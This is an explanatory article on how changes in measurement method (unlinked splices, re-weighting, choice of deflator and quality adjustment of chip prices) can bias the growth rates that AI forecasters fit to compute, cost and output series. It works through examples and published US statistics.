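# Measurement artefacts in long-run price and compute series used for AI trend analysis

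## How a change in measurement can look like a trend

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a few long numerical series, mainly the computing power that a dollar buys, the computation used to train a model, the price of running a trained model (called inference), and total economic output. These quantities have changed a great deal over the years, and so have the methods for measuring them. A measurement artefact is a movement in a series caused by a change in the method rather than in the quantity being measured. A forecaster who mistakes an artefact for growth will project the wrong growth rate into the future.

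### What a forecast takes from a series

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a family of compute-centric models that project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. Their central estimates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level) are now in the 2030s. Language models did the primary drafting of the review and RAND's researchers checked it, so it is more useful as an overview of methods than as evidence for any one date.

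Forecasters usually take a single number from each series, its slope on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line on this scale. On a base-10 scale, one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. If the line rises by b orders of magnitude a year, the quantity multiplies by 10^b each year and its doubling time is about 0.301/b years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks AI data, gives its slopes in all three forms. For example, it reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

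The other series yield slopes in the same way. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a slope of about −0.7 to −1 on the logarithmic scale. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fit exponential curves to a range of AI indicators and convert each into a doubling time. They extend the curve for the difficulty of tasks that models can complete, which is based on data from 2019–2025, to 2030, and project systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They also plot the trend in world economic output per head since 1950, in constant 2011 dollars, and compare five AI scenarios with it.

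All such projections assume that the past slope will continue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) states that its projection depends on the relation between training compute and the length of task a model can do, estimated on 2018–2025, remaining a good estimate from 2025 onwards. Such projections also assume that the past slope was correct to begin with.

### Indices, real values and splices

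Many of these series are constructed from other numbers. An index, for example, expresses each value as a percentage of the value in a reference period, which is therefore 100. If a chip cost $20,000 in 2020 and $15,000 in 2024, its price index with 2020 as the reference period is 75 in 2024. An index for many products also needs weights to combine them, and often an adjustment for quality, so it can change very differently from the prices buyers pay. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* cites a quality-adjusted index of mainframe prices, compiled by R. J. Gordon, that fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983. The prices of the machines on sale did not fall nearly as much, and most of the drop in the index came from buyers getting better machines for their money.

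Nominal values are measured in the prices of their own period. Statisticians convert them to real values, which represent constant purchasing power, by dividing by a price index called a deflator. Suppose that sales rise from $100 million to $110 million while the deflator rises from 100 to 104. Real sales in the second year are then 110/1.04, or about $106 million in first-year dollars, so real growth is about 6% instead of 10%. Any error in the deflator causes an error in the real series.

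A splice joins two series measured in different ways. If the series overlap, the ratio of the new value to the old value for the same period is the link factor. For example, if the old method gives 50 for a year and the new method gives 55, the link factor is 1.1, and multiplying the old values by 1.1 puts them on the new scale. Without this adjustment, the joined series jumps by 10% at the splice even if the measured quantity did not change.

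### From a measurement change to a wrong slope

Let x(t) be the true logarithm of the quantity at time t, and y(t) the logarithm of the published figure. Then

y(t) = x(t) + m(t),

where m(t) is the measurement term. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a change of unit that makes every figure eight times larger adds log10(8), about 0.90, to m.

Forecasters commonly fit the trend by ordinary least squares, which gives the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data. The slope of that line is the covariance of the series with time, divided by the variance of time. Because covariances add, the slope fitted to y is the slope fitted to x plus the slope fitted to the measurement term m. The error in the trend is therefore the slope fitted to m.

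If m is constant, that slope is zero. Moving the reference period of a whole index from 2010 to 2020 multiplies every value by the same number, which shifts the line up or down without tilting it. Quoting an entire series in a different unit does the same. Neither change can distort a growth rate, as long as it applies to every value.

If m drifts steadily by d a year, the fitted slope is off by exactly d, and the line has no kink for a reader to notice. Using nominal instead of constant dollars can introduce this kind of drift. Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to chip performance per dollar over the 12 quarters of 2023–2025 and got growth of 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. The difference, about 0.01 orders of magnitude a year, is due to consumer price inflation. It is small compared with the growth of computing, but over thirty years it would add up to a factor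 of more than two.

The remaining simple case is a step: m is zero up to some date and s from then on. Let the series run for T years and let the step come after a fraction f of them. Treat the observations as spread evenly from 0 to T. The variance of time is then T²/12. The average of time multiplied by the step is sT(1 − f²)/2, and the product of their separate averages is (T/2) × s(1 − f). Subtracting the second from the first gives the covariance, sTf(1 − f)/2. Dividing by the variance gives the error in the slope:

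bias ≈ 6sf(1 − f)/T.

*Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of atmospheric records, gives the same expression for series with independent random errors. The exact version, rewritten for n evenly spaced values with k before the step, is 6k(n − k)s/[n(n² − 1)] per interval.

The bias in the slope is proportional to the size of the step and is largest when the step falls in the middle of the series, where it equals 1.5s/T for a step of size s in a series T years long. A step one tenth of the way through produces about a third as much bias. Monthly data give nearly the same wrong slope as yearly data, because the approximate formula includes the length of the series in years but not the number of observations.

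### A ten-value example

A hypothetical series has ten yearly values of a computing performance measure that grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude (38%) a year. From the sixth year, the publisher uses a new unit that makes each figure 8 times as large, and joins the two halves of the series without a link factor.

| Year | Value in the old unit | Published value | Logarithm of published value |
|---|---|---|---|
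| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 5.01 | 40.1 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 6.92 | 55.3 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 9.55 | 76.4 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 13.2 | 105 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 146 | 2.16 |

Here s is 0.90, f is one half and T is 10, so the approximate bias is 6 × 0.90 × 0.25/10, or 0.135; the exact expression gives 0.137. The fitted slope is therefore about 0.28 instead of the true 0.14, which shortens the estimated doubling time from about 2.2 years to about 1.1. Extrapolated over another ten years, the fitted slope gives a 590-fold increase, compared with 25-fold for the true slope.

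The numbers are invented but plausible. Epoch AI reports that the performance of machine-learning chips, measured in a fixed 16-bit number format, has risen by 36% a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) puts the extra gain from switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits at a factor of ten.

In the example, a line fitted to years 1 to 5 has a slope of 0.14, and so does a line fitted to years 6 to 10. The false growth appears only in a fit that crosses the join between them. An analyst who fits a line to the latest five values each year, from year 5 to year 10, gets slopes of 0.14, 0.32, 0.41, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.14. These slopes look like a boom followed by a slowdown, although the true growth rate never changed.

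The same arithmetic can also hide growth. If the new unit had divided the last five figures by 8, the fitted slope would have been 0.003, or almost no trend. In either case, an analyst who knows the factor of 8 can correct the series by rescaling one half of it.

The same effect appears in real records. Weatherhead and colleagues fitted trends to three atmospheric series with a visible step, first ignoring the step and then estimating it along with the trend. The last column of the table below applies the approximate formula to their estimates of the step.

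| Record | Estimated step | Trend a year, step ignored | Trend a year, step included | Difference | 6sf(1 − f)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, Huancayo (Dobson units) | −11.3 | −1.07 | −0.04 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Temperature at the 100-millibar level, Hao (°C) | −3.1 | −0.164 | −0.001 | −0.163 | −0.164 |
| Ultraviolet radiation, Albuquerque (%) | −9.3 | −0.85 | +0.10 | −0.95 | −0.94 |

Each of the three trends looked statistically significant when the model ignored the step, at more than three standard deviations from zero. When the model included the step, two of the trends nearly disappeared and the third changed sign, though none of the new estimates is clearly different from zero. The results match the formula closely but not exactly, because the fitted models also account for seasons and for errors that carry over from one month to the next.

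### Sources of artefacts, and two things that resemble them

Changes in measurement affect the series that AI forecasters use in four main ways. Re-weighting changes the prices or quantities used to combine the items in an index, which can change the index's growth rate even when the data for each item stay the same. A change of unit measures the same activity in larger or smaller units, as when a chip's speed is given in 16-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones. Changes of definition or sample alter what the series covers, such as which AI models count as "frontier". Revised methods replace earlier estimates, sometimes for the whole past and sometimes only from a certain date.

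Official statisticians have long worked with much the same list. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) lists changes in base years, weights, concepts, definitions, classifications, sampling and estimation among the main causes of breaks in a series. It distinguishes these from breaks caused by real-world events, such as a war, a natural disaster or a new tax.

A least-squares line cannot distinguish a real jump from an artefact, because jumps of the same size tilt it equally. Weatherhead and colleagues could not establish a cause for all three of their steps, so some may have been changes in the atmosphere rather than in the instruments. After an eightfold jump, a forecast should start from the higher level only if the jump was real, and even then a line drawn through the jump overstates the rate of growth. AI series also contain real breaks. Epoch AI estimates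 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and it links the earlier figure to the surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT. To tell whether a break is real or an artefact, one needs to know how the series was compiled.

Artefacts also differ from random error, which scatters values around the truth in both directions and mostly averages out with enough observations. An artefact shifts every value after the change in the same direction. The ten-value series contains no random error, yet the usual 95% confidence interval for its slope, 0.21 to 0.34, excludes the true value of 0.14, even though the fitted line accounts for 93% of the variance. The interval is calculated as if the gaps between the line and the data were random noise, when they come from a single step. Published statistics can encourage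 the same mistake, because agencies often give detailed figures for sampling error, which formulas can estimate, but only general remarks about errors from definitions, coverage and processing. The OECD warns that this may give readers the impression that sampling error is by far the more important.

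## Re-based price indices and the choice of deflator

Statisticians use "re-basing" for two different operations. One moves the reference period and leaves growth rates unchanged. The other, re-weighting, can change them substantially. Agencies often do both in the same release and give the result a single label, such as "2017=100", so a forecaster cannot tell from the label whether growth rates have changed.

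### Moving the reference period

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles a quality-adjusted price index for final sales of computers as part of the national accounts. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes the index in the table *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)* (2026), with 2017 as the reference period. Dividing every value by the value for another year and multiplying by 100 makes that year the new reference period.

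| Reference period | 1978 | 1989 | 2017 | Average change a year, 1978–1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017=100 | 41,956.989 | 7,946.874 | 100 | −14.0% |
| 1989=100 | 528.0 | 100 | 1.258 | −14.0% |
| 1978=100 | 100 | 18.9 | 0.238 | −14.0% |

Changes in index points depend on the reference period. From 1978 to 1979 the index fell 15.9%, which is 6,665 points with 2017=100 but 15.9 points with 1978=100. An analyst who fits a straight line to the index rather than its logarithm therefore gets a slope that readers can't interpret without knowing the reference period.

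A reference period can distort growth rates only through rounding. If BEA had kept 1978=100 and printed one decimal place, the index would have been 0.3 every year from 2010 to 2015 and 0.2 from 2016 until 2025. Prices would have appeared flat for five years and then fallen by a third in a single year. In the unrounded data, they fell by 25% between 2010 and 2015 and by 5.6% in 2016. More decimal places or a later reference period would remove the problem.

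Reference years also affect how people read charts. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide collection from an investment firm, plots the training compute of notable AI models, growing at 360% a year, alongside the US consumer price index for information technology, which equals 100 on 1 January 1989. Choosing 1989 sets the numbers on the price axis but doesn't change the shape of the line. The point where the falling price line crosses the rising compute figures depends on the two scales, so it carries no information. The price axis starts at zero, so it is linear, not logarithmic, and on a linear scale the later part of a long decline looks flat whatever the reference year. For example, with 1989=100, BEA's computer index fell from 1.85 in 2010 to 1.26 in 2024, a 32% drop that would take up less than one point on an axis running to 100.

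### Changing the weights

To combine different goods into one measure of output, a statistician has to value the quantities at some set of prices. Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity of each good in the earlier period, p₁ and q₁ the same in the later period, and Σ a sum over all goods. The standard quantity indices are:

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

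The Laspeyres index values both periods at the old prices, the Paasche index values both at the new prices, and the Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two.

In a hypothetical economy that makes computers and other goods, computer output rises from 10 units to 100 while the price of a computer falls from $10 to $1. Output of other goods rises from 900 units to 990 at a constant price of $1.

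| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at old prices (Laspeyres) | $1,000 | $1,990 | 99% |
| Value at new prices (Paasche) | $910 | $1,090 | 20% |
| Fisher | | | 54% |

Computers account for 10% of the earlier period's output at the old prices, so their ninefold increase adds 90 percentage points to growth. At the new prices they account for only 1.1% and add about 10 points. Other goods add about 9 points at the old prices and 10 at the new. Both rows use the same quantities, and almost all of the difference between 99% and 20% growth comes from the price assigned to a computer.

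Valuing output at early prices usually gives faster growth than valuing it at late prices, because buyers shift towards goods that become relatively cheaper. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, and American statisticians call the resulting error substitution bias. The effect depends on prices and quantities moving in opposite directions, and sometimes they do not. In *BEA’s Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker give the example of the military build-up for the Korean War. Government purchases grew fast in that expansion and their relative price later rose, so valuing them at late prices raised measured growth.

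The same ambiguity affects deflators. In the example, spending rises from $1,000 to $1,090, or 9%. Prices fell by 45% if real output grew by 99%, but by only 9% if it grew by 20%. The Fisher price index falls by 29%, and multiplying it by the Fisher quantity index gives exactly the change in spending (0.706 × 1.544 = 1.09).

### Why the US accounts adopted chain weighting

From about the Second World War until the mid-1990s, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measured real output at the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward every few years. Computers made this method increasingly awkward, because each new base year reduced the weight of this fast-growing sector and so reduced measured growth. *Chain-weighting* (Steindel, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, December 1995) reports that the price index for office and computing equipment fell by an average of 11.0% a year from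 1985 to 1995, while real spending on it grew by 20.9% a year. BEA estimated that the move from 1982 to 1987 prices cut average GDP growth in 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points.

BEA's decision in the mid-1980s to adjust computer prices for quality had made the problem worse, because the adjusted prices fell much faster. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 with four sets of fixed prices:

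| Prices used as weights | Real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, thinks even these figures are too low, because he used broader categories than BEA did. His method gives 5.5% at 1992 prices, compared with 6.6% in BEA's unpublished calculation.

Since 1996, BEA has calculated a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplied these links together, instead of using a single base year. Growth in 1990, for example, now depends only on the prices and quantities of 1989 and 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1995) called this the most radical change in a package of reforms to official statistics. When BEA announced the change, it cited one quarter in which the fixed-weight measure showed growth and the chain-type measure showed a decline. The old measure had also understated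 growth in earlier post-war expansions and overstated it in the 1990s. According to Landefeld and Parker, this may have made the 1990s look stronger relative to those expansions by roughly one percentage point a year.

A false acceleration is the more dangerous error for trend analysis. Steindel illustrates the method with an economy that produces only potato chips and computers. Every five years, computer output doubles and the price of a computer halves, while potato chip output rises slowly. The table shows percentage growth over each period.

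| Prices used as weights | 1977–82 | 1982–87 | 1987–92 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 40.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 | 253.3 |
| 1982 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 45.0 | 141.7 |
| 1987 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 81.5 |
| 1992 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 53.1 |
| Chained | 32.5 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 107.8 |

Measured at any of the four sets of fixed prices, growth speeds up, although neither product is growing faster. Growth in the chained measure, which here averages the growth rates at the prices of the two end years, slows down. Spending on computers stays at $10,000 while total spending rises, so computers' share of the total falls from 33% to 18%.

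With fixed weights, the growth rate of the total moves over time towards that of its fastest-growing part. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* gives an example in which consumers always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges, and productivity rises by 10% a year in computers but not at all in oranges. If output grows at the same rate as productivity, total growth measured at first-year prices starts at 5% a year and reaches 8.7% after twenty years, while chained growth stays at 4.9%.

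This bias complicated a 1995 debate about technology and productivity. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, *Has the Productivity Trend*, Filardo re-examined an apparent pickup in US productivity using chain-weighted data, partly because the conventional measure had recently been biased upwards. Steindel expected the new method to leave much less evidence that productivity had grown faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s, when growth was disappointing. An index of AI output that valued today's tokens at 2023 prices would tend to accelerate in the same way.

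### Adding and subtracting chained dollars

BEA also publishes its chained indices in dollars. It sets real output equal to actual spending in the reference year and applies the chained growth rates from there. The components of these "chained dollar" series do not sum to the total. In the two-good economy, with the earlier period as reference, Fisher growth of 54% puts total output in the later period at $1,544. Computers come to $1,000 (100 units at $10) and other goods to $990, which add up to $1,990. The total reflects the falling price of computers, but the figure for computers alone still values each machine at $10.

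Subtraction produces even larger errors. Output of other goods rose by 10% from the original $900, but subtracting $1,000 of computers from the $1,544 total leaves $544, which implies a 40% fall. Dividing $1,000 by $1,544 gives computers a 65% share, although buyers spend only 9% of their money on them.

Whelan found that economists were making these mistakes with real data. Published real GDP grew by 3.8% a year over 1996–98. When he subtracted real computer output from the total, the rest of the economy appeared to have grown by only 2.1%, which would mean that computers contributed 1.7 percentage points. A proper calculation put growth in the rest of the economy at 3.2% and the contribution of computers at 0.6 points. The approximation behind such a calculation is

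growth of total ≈ θ × growth of part + (1 − θ) × growth of the rest,

where θ is the part's average share of spending in the two periods. Computer output was growing by 60% a year, so a contribution of 0.6 points corresponds to a spending share of about 1%.

Real ratios mislead in the same way. The ratio of investment in information-processing equipment to all equipment investment rose from 0.07 in 1970 to 0.50 in 1998 in chained 1992 dollars, but only from 0.22 to 0.34 in nominal dollars. By Whelan's contribution formula, the technology still accounted for 63% of the increase in real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998. Forecasters should likewise use contributions to growth to measure how much of recent economic growth came from AI data centres, and spending shares to measure where the money goes.

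The gap between the total and the sum of its parts widens with distance from the reference year. Whelan added up the 24 components of US equipment investment in 1992 dollars, and the sum was 15% above the published total for 1998 and 46% above it for 1960. Landefeld and Parker measured how the choice of reference year affects a breakdown of growth in the 1954–57 expansion. In 1992 dollars, business equipment contributed 6.2% of GDP growth, and 8.4% was not attributed to any category. With the end of 1955 as the reference period, equipment contributed 10.1% and almost no growth was left unattributed.

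### Chain drift and mixed dollars

A chained index can also fail to return to its starting value when prices and quantities return to theirs, a problem called chain drift. Suppose the two-good economy returns in a third period to the prices and quantities of the first. The chained Laspeyres index is then 1.99 × 910/1,090 = 1.66, as if output were 66% higher than at the start. The chained Paasche index ends at 0.60. The chained Fisher index returns to exactly 1 because its second step cancels its first.

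Even a chained Fisher index can drift over several periods. For example, a memory chip costs $10, drops to $5 in a sale, and returns to $10 for the next two periods. Buyers take 10 chips at first, 100 during the sale, only 1 in the next period because they have stocked up, and then 10 again. If they also buy 100 units of another good at $1 in every period, the chained Fisher quantity index ends at 1.13 instead of 1, even though all prices and quantities have returned to their starting values. Annual accounts have little exposure to such drift because most relative prices move in one direction for years, but monthly indices for goods with frequent discounts have more. Some countries update their weights only every several years and link the resulting Laspeyres indices. Landefeld and Parker consider this practice vulnerable when relative prices change quickly, as in an energy crisis.

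A more common mistake is to combine figures in dollars of different years in one series. If consumer prices rose by 10% between the two reference years, this adds a false step of 0.04 orders of magnitude. Halfway through an eight-year series, a step of that size changes the fitted growth rate by about 1.8% a year. The step can be much larger when the deflator is a computer price index. BEA's index for final sales of computers fell from 5,163 in 1992 to 100 in 2017, so the same sales are 52 times as large in 1992 dollars as in 2017 dollars. An analyst who notices the change of dollars can remove either step completely with a link factor.

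### What a deflator measures in AI investment

The choice of deflator for AI investment depends on what the real series is meant to measure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains in its notes that deflating by the prices of the specific goods and services AI investors buy would show how much they bought, which statisticians call a volume measure. No comprehensive index of these prices exists, although some crucial AI technology has clearly become much cheaper. After some debate, the organisation chose the US consumer price index (CPI), so its series measures opportunity cost, meaning what else the same money could have bought.

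The two meanings lead to very different growth rates. Suppose that spending on AI hardware rose tenfold, in current dollars, between 2017 and 2025.

| Deflator | Growth of the real series, 2017–2025 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 33% |
| Consumer prices, rising by 3% a year | 7.9-fold | 29% |
| BEA's index for final sales of computers | 10-fold | 33% |
| Price of chip performance, falling by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year | 132-fold | 84% |

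The last row uses a published estimate of the trend in the price of AI chip performance at a fixed 32-bit number format. It is the best guide to how much computing power the money bought, but it applies only to spending on chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of four large models, including pay in shares. Dividing a whole AI budget by the price of chip performance would treat engineers' salaries as if each dollar bought more engineering every year, at the same rate as it buys more chip performance.

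Unlike chip prices, the official price index for final sales of computers has barely moved since 2017. Other official computer indices differ from it. FRED's *Final sales of computers to domestic purchasers (chain-type price index)* (2026) fell by a factor of 233 between 1978 and 2017, or 13.0% a year, while the final-sales index fell by a factor of 420, or 14.3% a year. The two cover different machines, because the index for domestic purchasers includes imported computers and leaves out exports. Between 2013 and 2025, the official indices differed even in direction. The final-sales index fell by 18% and the index for domestic purchasers by 14%, while the yearly changes in FRED's *Computers and Peripheral Equipment (chain-type price index)* (2026), which covers business investment, compound to a rise of about 2%. An analyst should therefore name the exact series, since "deflated by computer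 prices" could mean any of these.

When consumer prices are rising, deflating by them lowers the growth rate of a spending series but raises the growth rate of performance per dollar, because dollars are in the denominator.

### Training costs in 2023 dollars

The best-known series of AI training costs already includes two adjustments for price change. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They started with the purchase price of the chips and reduced it by 0.14 orders of magnitude for every year before training began, since newer hardware makes older hardware less valuable. They then charged each run for the value its chips lost during training and added the cost of energy. The resulting costs, in 2023 dollars, grow by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

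Published descriptions conflict on which deflator was used to convert those costs to 2023 dollars. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) republishes the series and names the US CPI. The research team's code repository, Epoch AI's *training-cost-trends*, contains a producer price index for data processing and hosting services (PCU518210518210) and describes it as the index used to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data retrieved its copy in June 2024 and the repository lists results from March 2025, so the method may have changed in between, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

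The choice between the two indices has little effect on the trend. If one rose 3 percentage points a year faster than the other, switching between them would move the growth factor from 2.4 to about 2.5. Leaving out Google's own chips, for which the team had to estimate a production cost, moves it to about 3. A deflator that tracked the price of computing would have a larger effect. Such a deflator would add 0.14 orders of magnitude a year to the cost series' 0.38, for a total of 0.52, which means the amount of 32-bit computing bought grew by a factor of 3.3 a year.

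The deflator matters more for the level of a forecast. Cottier and colleagues project that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. If that figure is in 2023 dollars, like the data behind it, it equals about $1.1 billion in early-2027 dollars, assuming 3% annual inflation. Anyone checking the forecast against a company's announced spending should first put both figures in the same year's dollars.

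### The missing prices of October 2025

Deflators also contain artefacts, including a recent one in the US CPI caused by the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency could not collect survey prices for October, so it carried forward September's prices for most goods and services. For rents it used April's prices, because it samples rents in six groups and surveys each group every six months.

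As a result, the rent index did not move between September and October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later recalculated it using several other methods of filling in the missing data. Compared with these alternatives, the published 12-month increase was about 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points too low for rents, and 0.28 to 0.61 points too low for the equivalent measure of homeowners' housing costs. The understatement lasted until the agency surveyed the missing group again in April 2026. The rent index then rose by 0.49% in a single month, after 0.16% in March, as it returned to the level that the alternatives gave.

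The annual average for 2025 is also slightly off, because it covers eleven months for most series. If prices rose steadily by 3% over the year, leaving out October would lower the average by about 0.08%. Our World in Data averages the monthly CPI to deflate its series on chip performance, so this error would carry over into its figure for 2025. The shutdown may also affect the weights, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates them using a household spending survey that collected no data in October or November.

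These errors are all too small to matter when measuring the growth of AI computing. Even if the entire CPI had been 0.6% too low, the error would be 0.0026 orders of magnitude. Training costs grow by that much in two or three days at the rate Cottier and colleagues estimate. Training compute for frontier language models grows by that much in less than two days.

The same error is serious for national output, which grows much more slowly. An economy whose real output per head grows by 2% a year takes nearly four months to grow by 0.6%. BEA uses detailed consumer price indices to deflate much of household spending; in 1997, Landefeld and Parker estimated the share at about three quarters. If BEA used the carried-forward figures without correcting them, it would have understated inflation and overstated real growth at the end of 2025, then made the opposite error in the spring of 2026.

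## Quality adjustment in the prices of chips and computers

Quality adjustment can distort a price index far more than the missing prices of October 2025 did. For computer chips, two methods can give results that differ by more than 30 percentage points a year. Between 2004 and 2013, the official US price index for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run most computers, fell about 6-fold, while one academic index fell nearly 200-fold. Economists who studied the same price lists from Intel, the dominant producer, disagree about which index is more accurate.

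### Matched-model and hedonic indices

The official index was a Bureau of Labor Statistics producer price index (PPI), which the agency calculated with the matched-model method. For each model on sale in both of two neighbouring periods, a statistician divides the later price by the earlier one, then averages these ratios, with weights if sales data exist. Multiplying the averages together, period after period, gives the index. A model on sale in only one of the two periods is left out of that comparison.

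This holds quality constant, because each ratio compares a chip with itself. But the index reflects a new chip's advantage only if sellers respond by cutting the prices of older ones. Suppose a manufacturer sells a basic chip with a performance score of 100 for $200 and a better one with a score of 200 for $400. A year later it launches replacements that are 40% faster at the same two prices, and keeps the old pair on sale. If it cuts the old chips to $143 and $286, they offer the same performance per dollar as the new ones, and the matched-model index falls by 29%. If it leaves the old prices alone, the index does not change, although buyers of the new chips get 40% more performance per dollar.

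A hedonic index compares different models with each other. The usual version, the time-dummy regression, is

ln Pᵢₜ = α + β ln Qᵢₜ + δDₜ + εᵢₜ,

where P is the price of chip i in period t, Q is its performance, D is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, and ε is the error. The coefficient β measures how steeply price rises with performance. The coefficient δ is the change in log price at a given level of performance, so the index changes by roughly e^δ − 1. With least squares, δ equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average log performance.

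In the example, a chip with twice the performance costs twice as much, so β is 1. The average price of new chips stays the same while their performance rises by 40%, so if the regression includes only new chips, the index falls by 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%.

| Index | Old chips cut in price | Old chips keep their price |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model | −29% | 0% |
| Hedonic, all chips on sale | −29% | −14% |
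| Hedonic, new chips only | −29% | −29% |

When sellers reprice their old stock, the choice of method makes no difference. When they don't, it decides the answer.

The regression needs prices that buyers actually paid and a measure of quality that covers everything they paid for. It also assumes that β is the same in both periods, which is why analysts often run it on two neighbouring years at a time. Without sales figures, it gives a chip that nobody buys the same weight as a bestseller.

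### Intel's price lists

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that Intel's pricing moved from the left-hand column of this table towards the right-hand one. They used Intel's wholesale list prices for desktop processors to calculate the share of new models that had a price cut within a year of launch. That share fell from 100% for chips launched in 2000 and 2001 to about 60% for those launched in 2004–2009 and about 20% for those launched in 2010–2012.

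Byrne and colleagues could not tell why Intel's list prices for older chips had stopped falling. Intel may have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers discounts that its lists did not show. Either way, a regression on all listed prices would include old chips at prices that few customers paid. They therefore prefer an index that uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip.

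They measured quality with test scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose benchmarks time a processor on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. SPEC scores existed for 177 of the processors, about half. For comparison, they ran a second set of regressions on technical characteristics, including clock speed (the number of basic steps a chip takes per second), the number of processing cores and the amount of memory on the chip.

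| Average change a year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The indices roughly agree until 2004, as expected if Intel was repricing its old chips, and then diverge. A working-paper version, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015), reached the same conclusion, though the details differed. Its preferred index tracked the PPI closely through 2004 and then fell by 43% a year over 2008–2013, while the PPI fell by 8% a year.

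Some of Byrne and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on a regression. The average launch price of the chips with SPEC scores fell by 11% a year over 2000–2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end, while SPEC performance rose by 29% a year after 2004. Together these figures imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (1 − 0.89/1.29). The characteristics regression implies that chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues think it relied too heavily on clock speed, which stalled around 2004 because faster chips overheated. Intel then raised performance by other means, such as adding cores.

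The sample is a weaker point, because it includes only chips with SPEC scores. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues tested for bias by building a matched-model index for each group, and the two indexes moved alike. But they also argue that matched-model indexes after 2004 leave out most of what new chips contribute, so this test could easily have missed a difference between the groups.

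The measured rate of decline also depends on which prices are used. For 2009–2013, using all listed prices instead of only early ones lowered the annual decline from 42% to 27%. Economists had faced the same problem with mainframes. R. J. Gordon was among those who argued for using only launch prices, partly because IBM's list prices for older machines might leave out discounts. His index fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983, which equals an average decline of 19.2% a year. An annual rate three percentage points lower would have given a fall of about 290-fold over the same period.

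### The case for a real slowdown

Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, built an alternative index from Intel's list prices. He included every desktop processor on the lists, regardless of its age or whether it had a SPEC score, and ran a regression for each pair of consecutive price lists from 1996 to 2014. He controlled for technical characteristics including clock speed, cores, memory, power use and architecture. He also built an index from internet retailers' prices.

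| Average change a year | Hedonic, list prices | Hedonic, retail prices | Official PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001–Apr 2004 | −49.6% | −40.2% | −47.1% |
| Apr 2004–Jan 2006 | −9.6% | −4.6% | −25.2% |
| Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | −35.4% | −19.9% | −29.0% |
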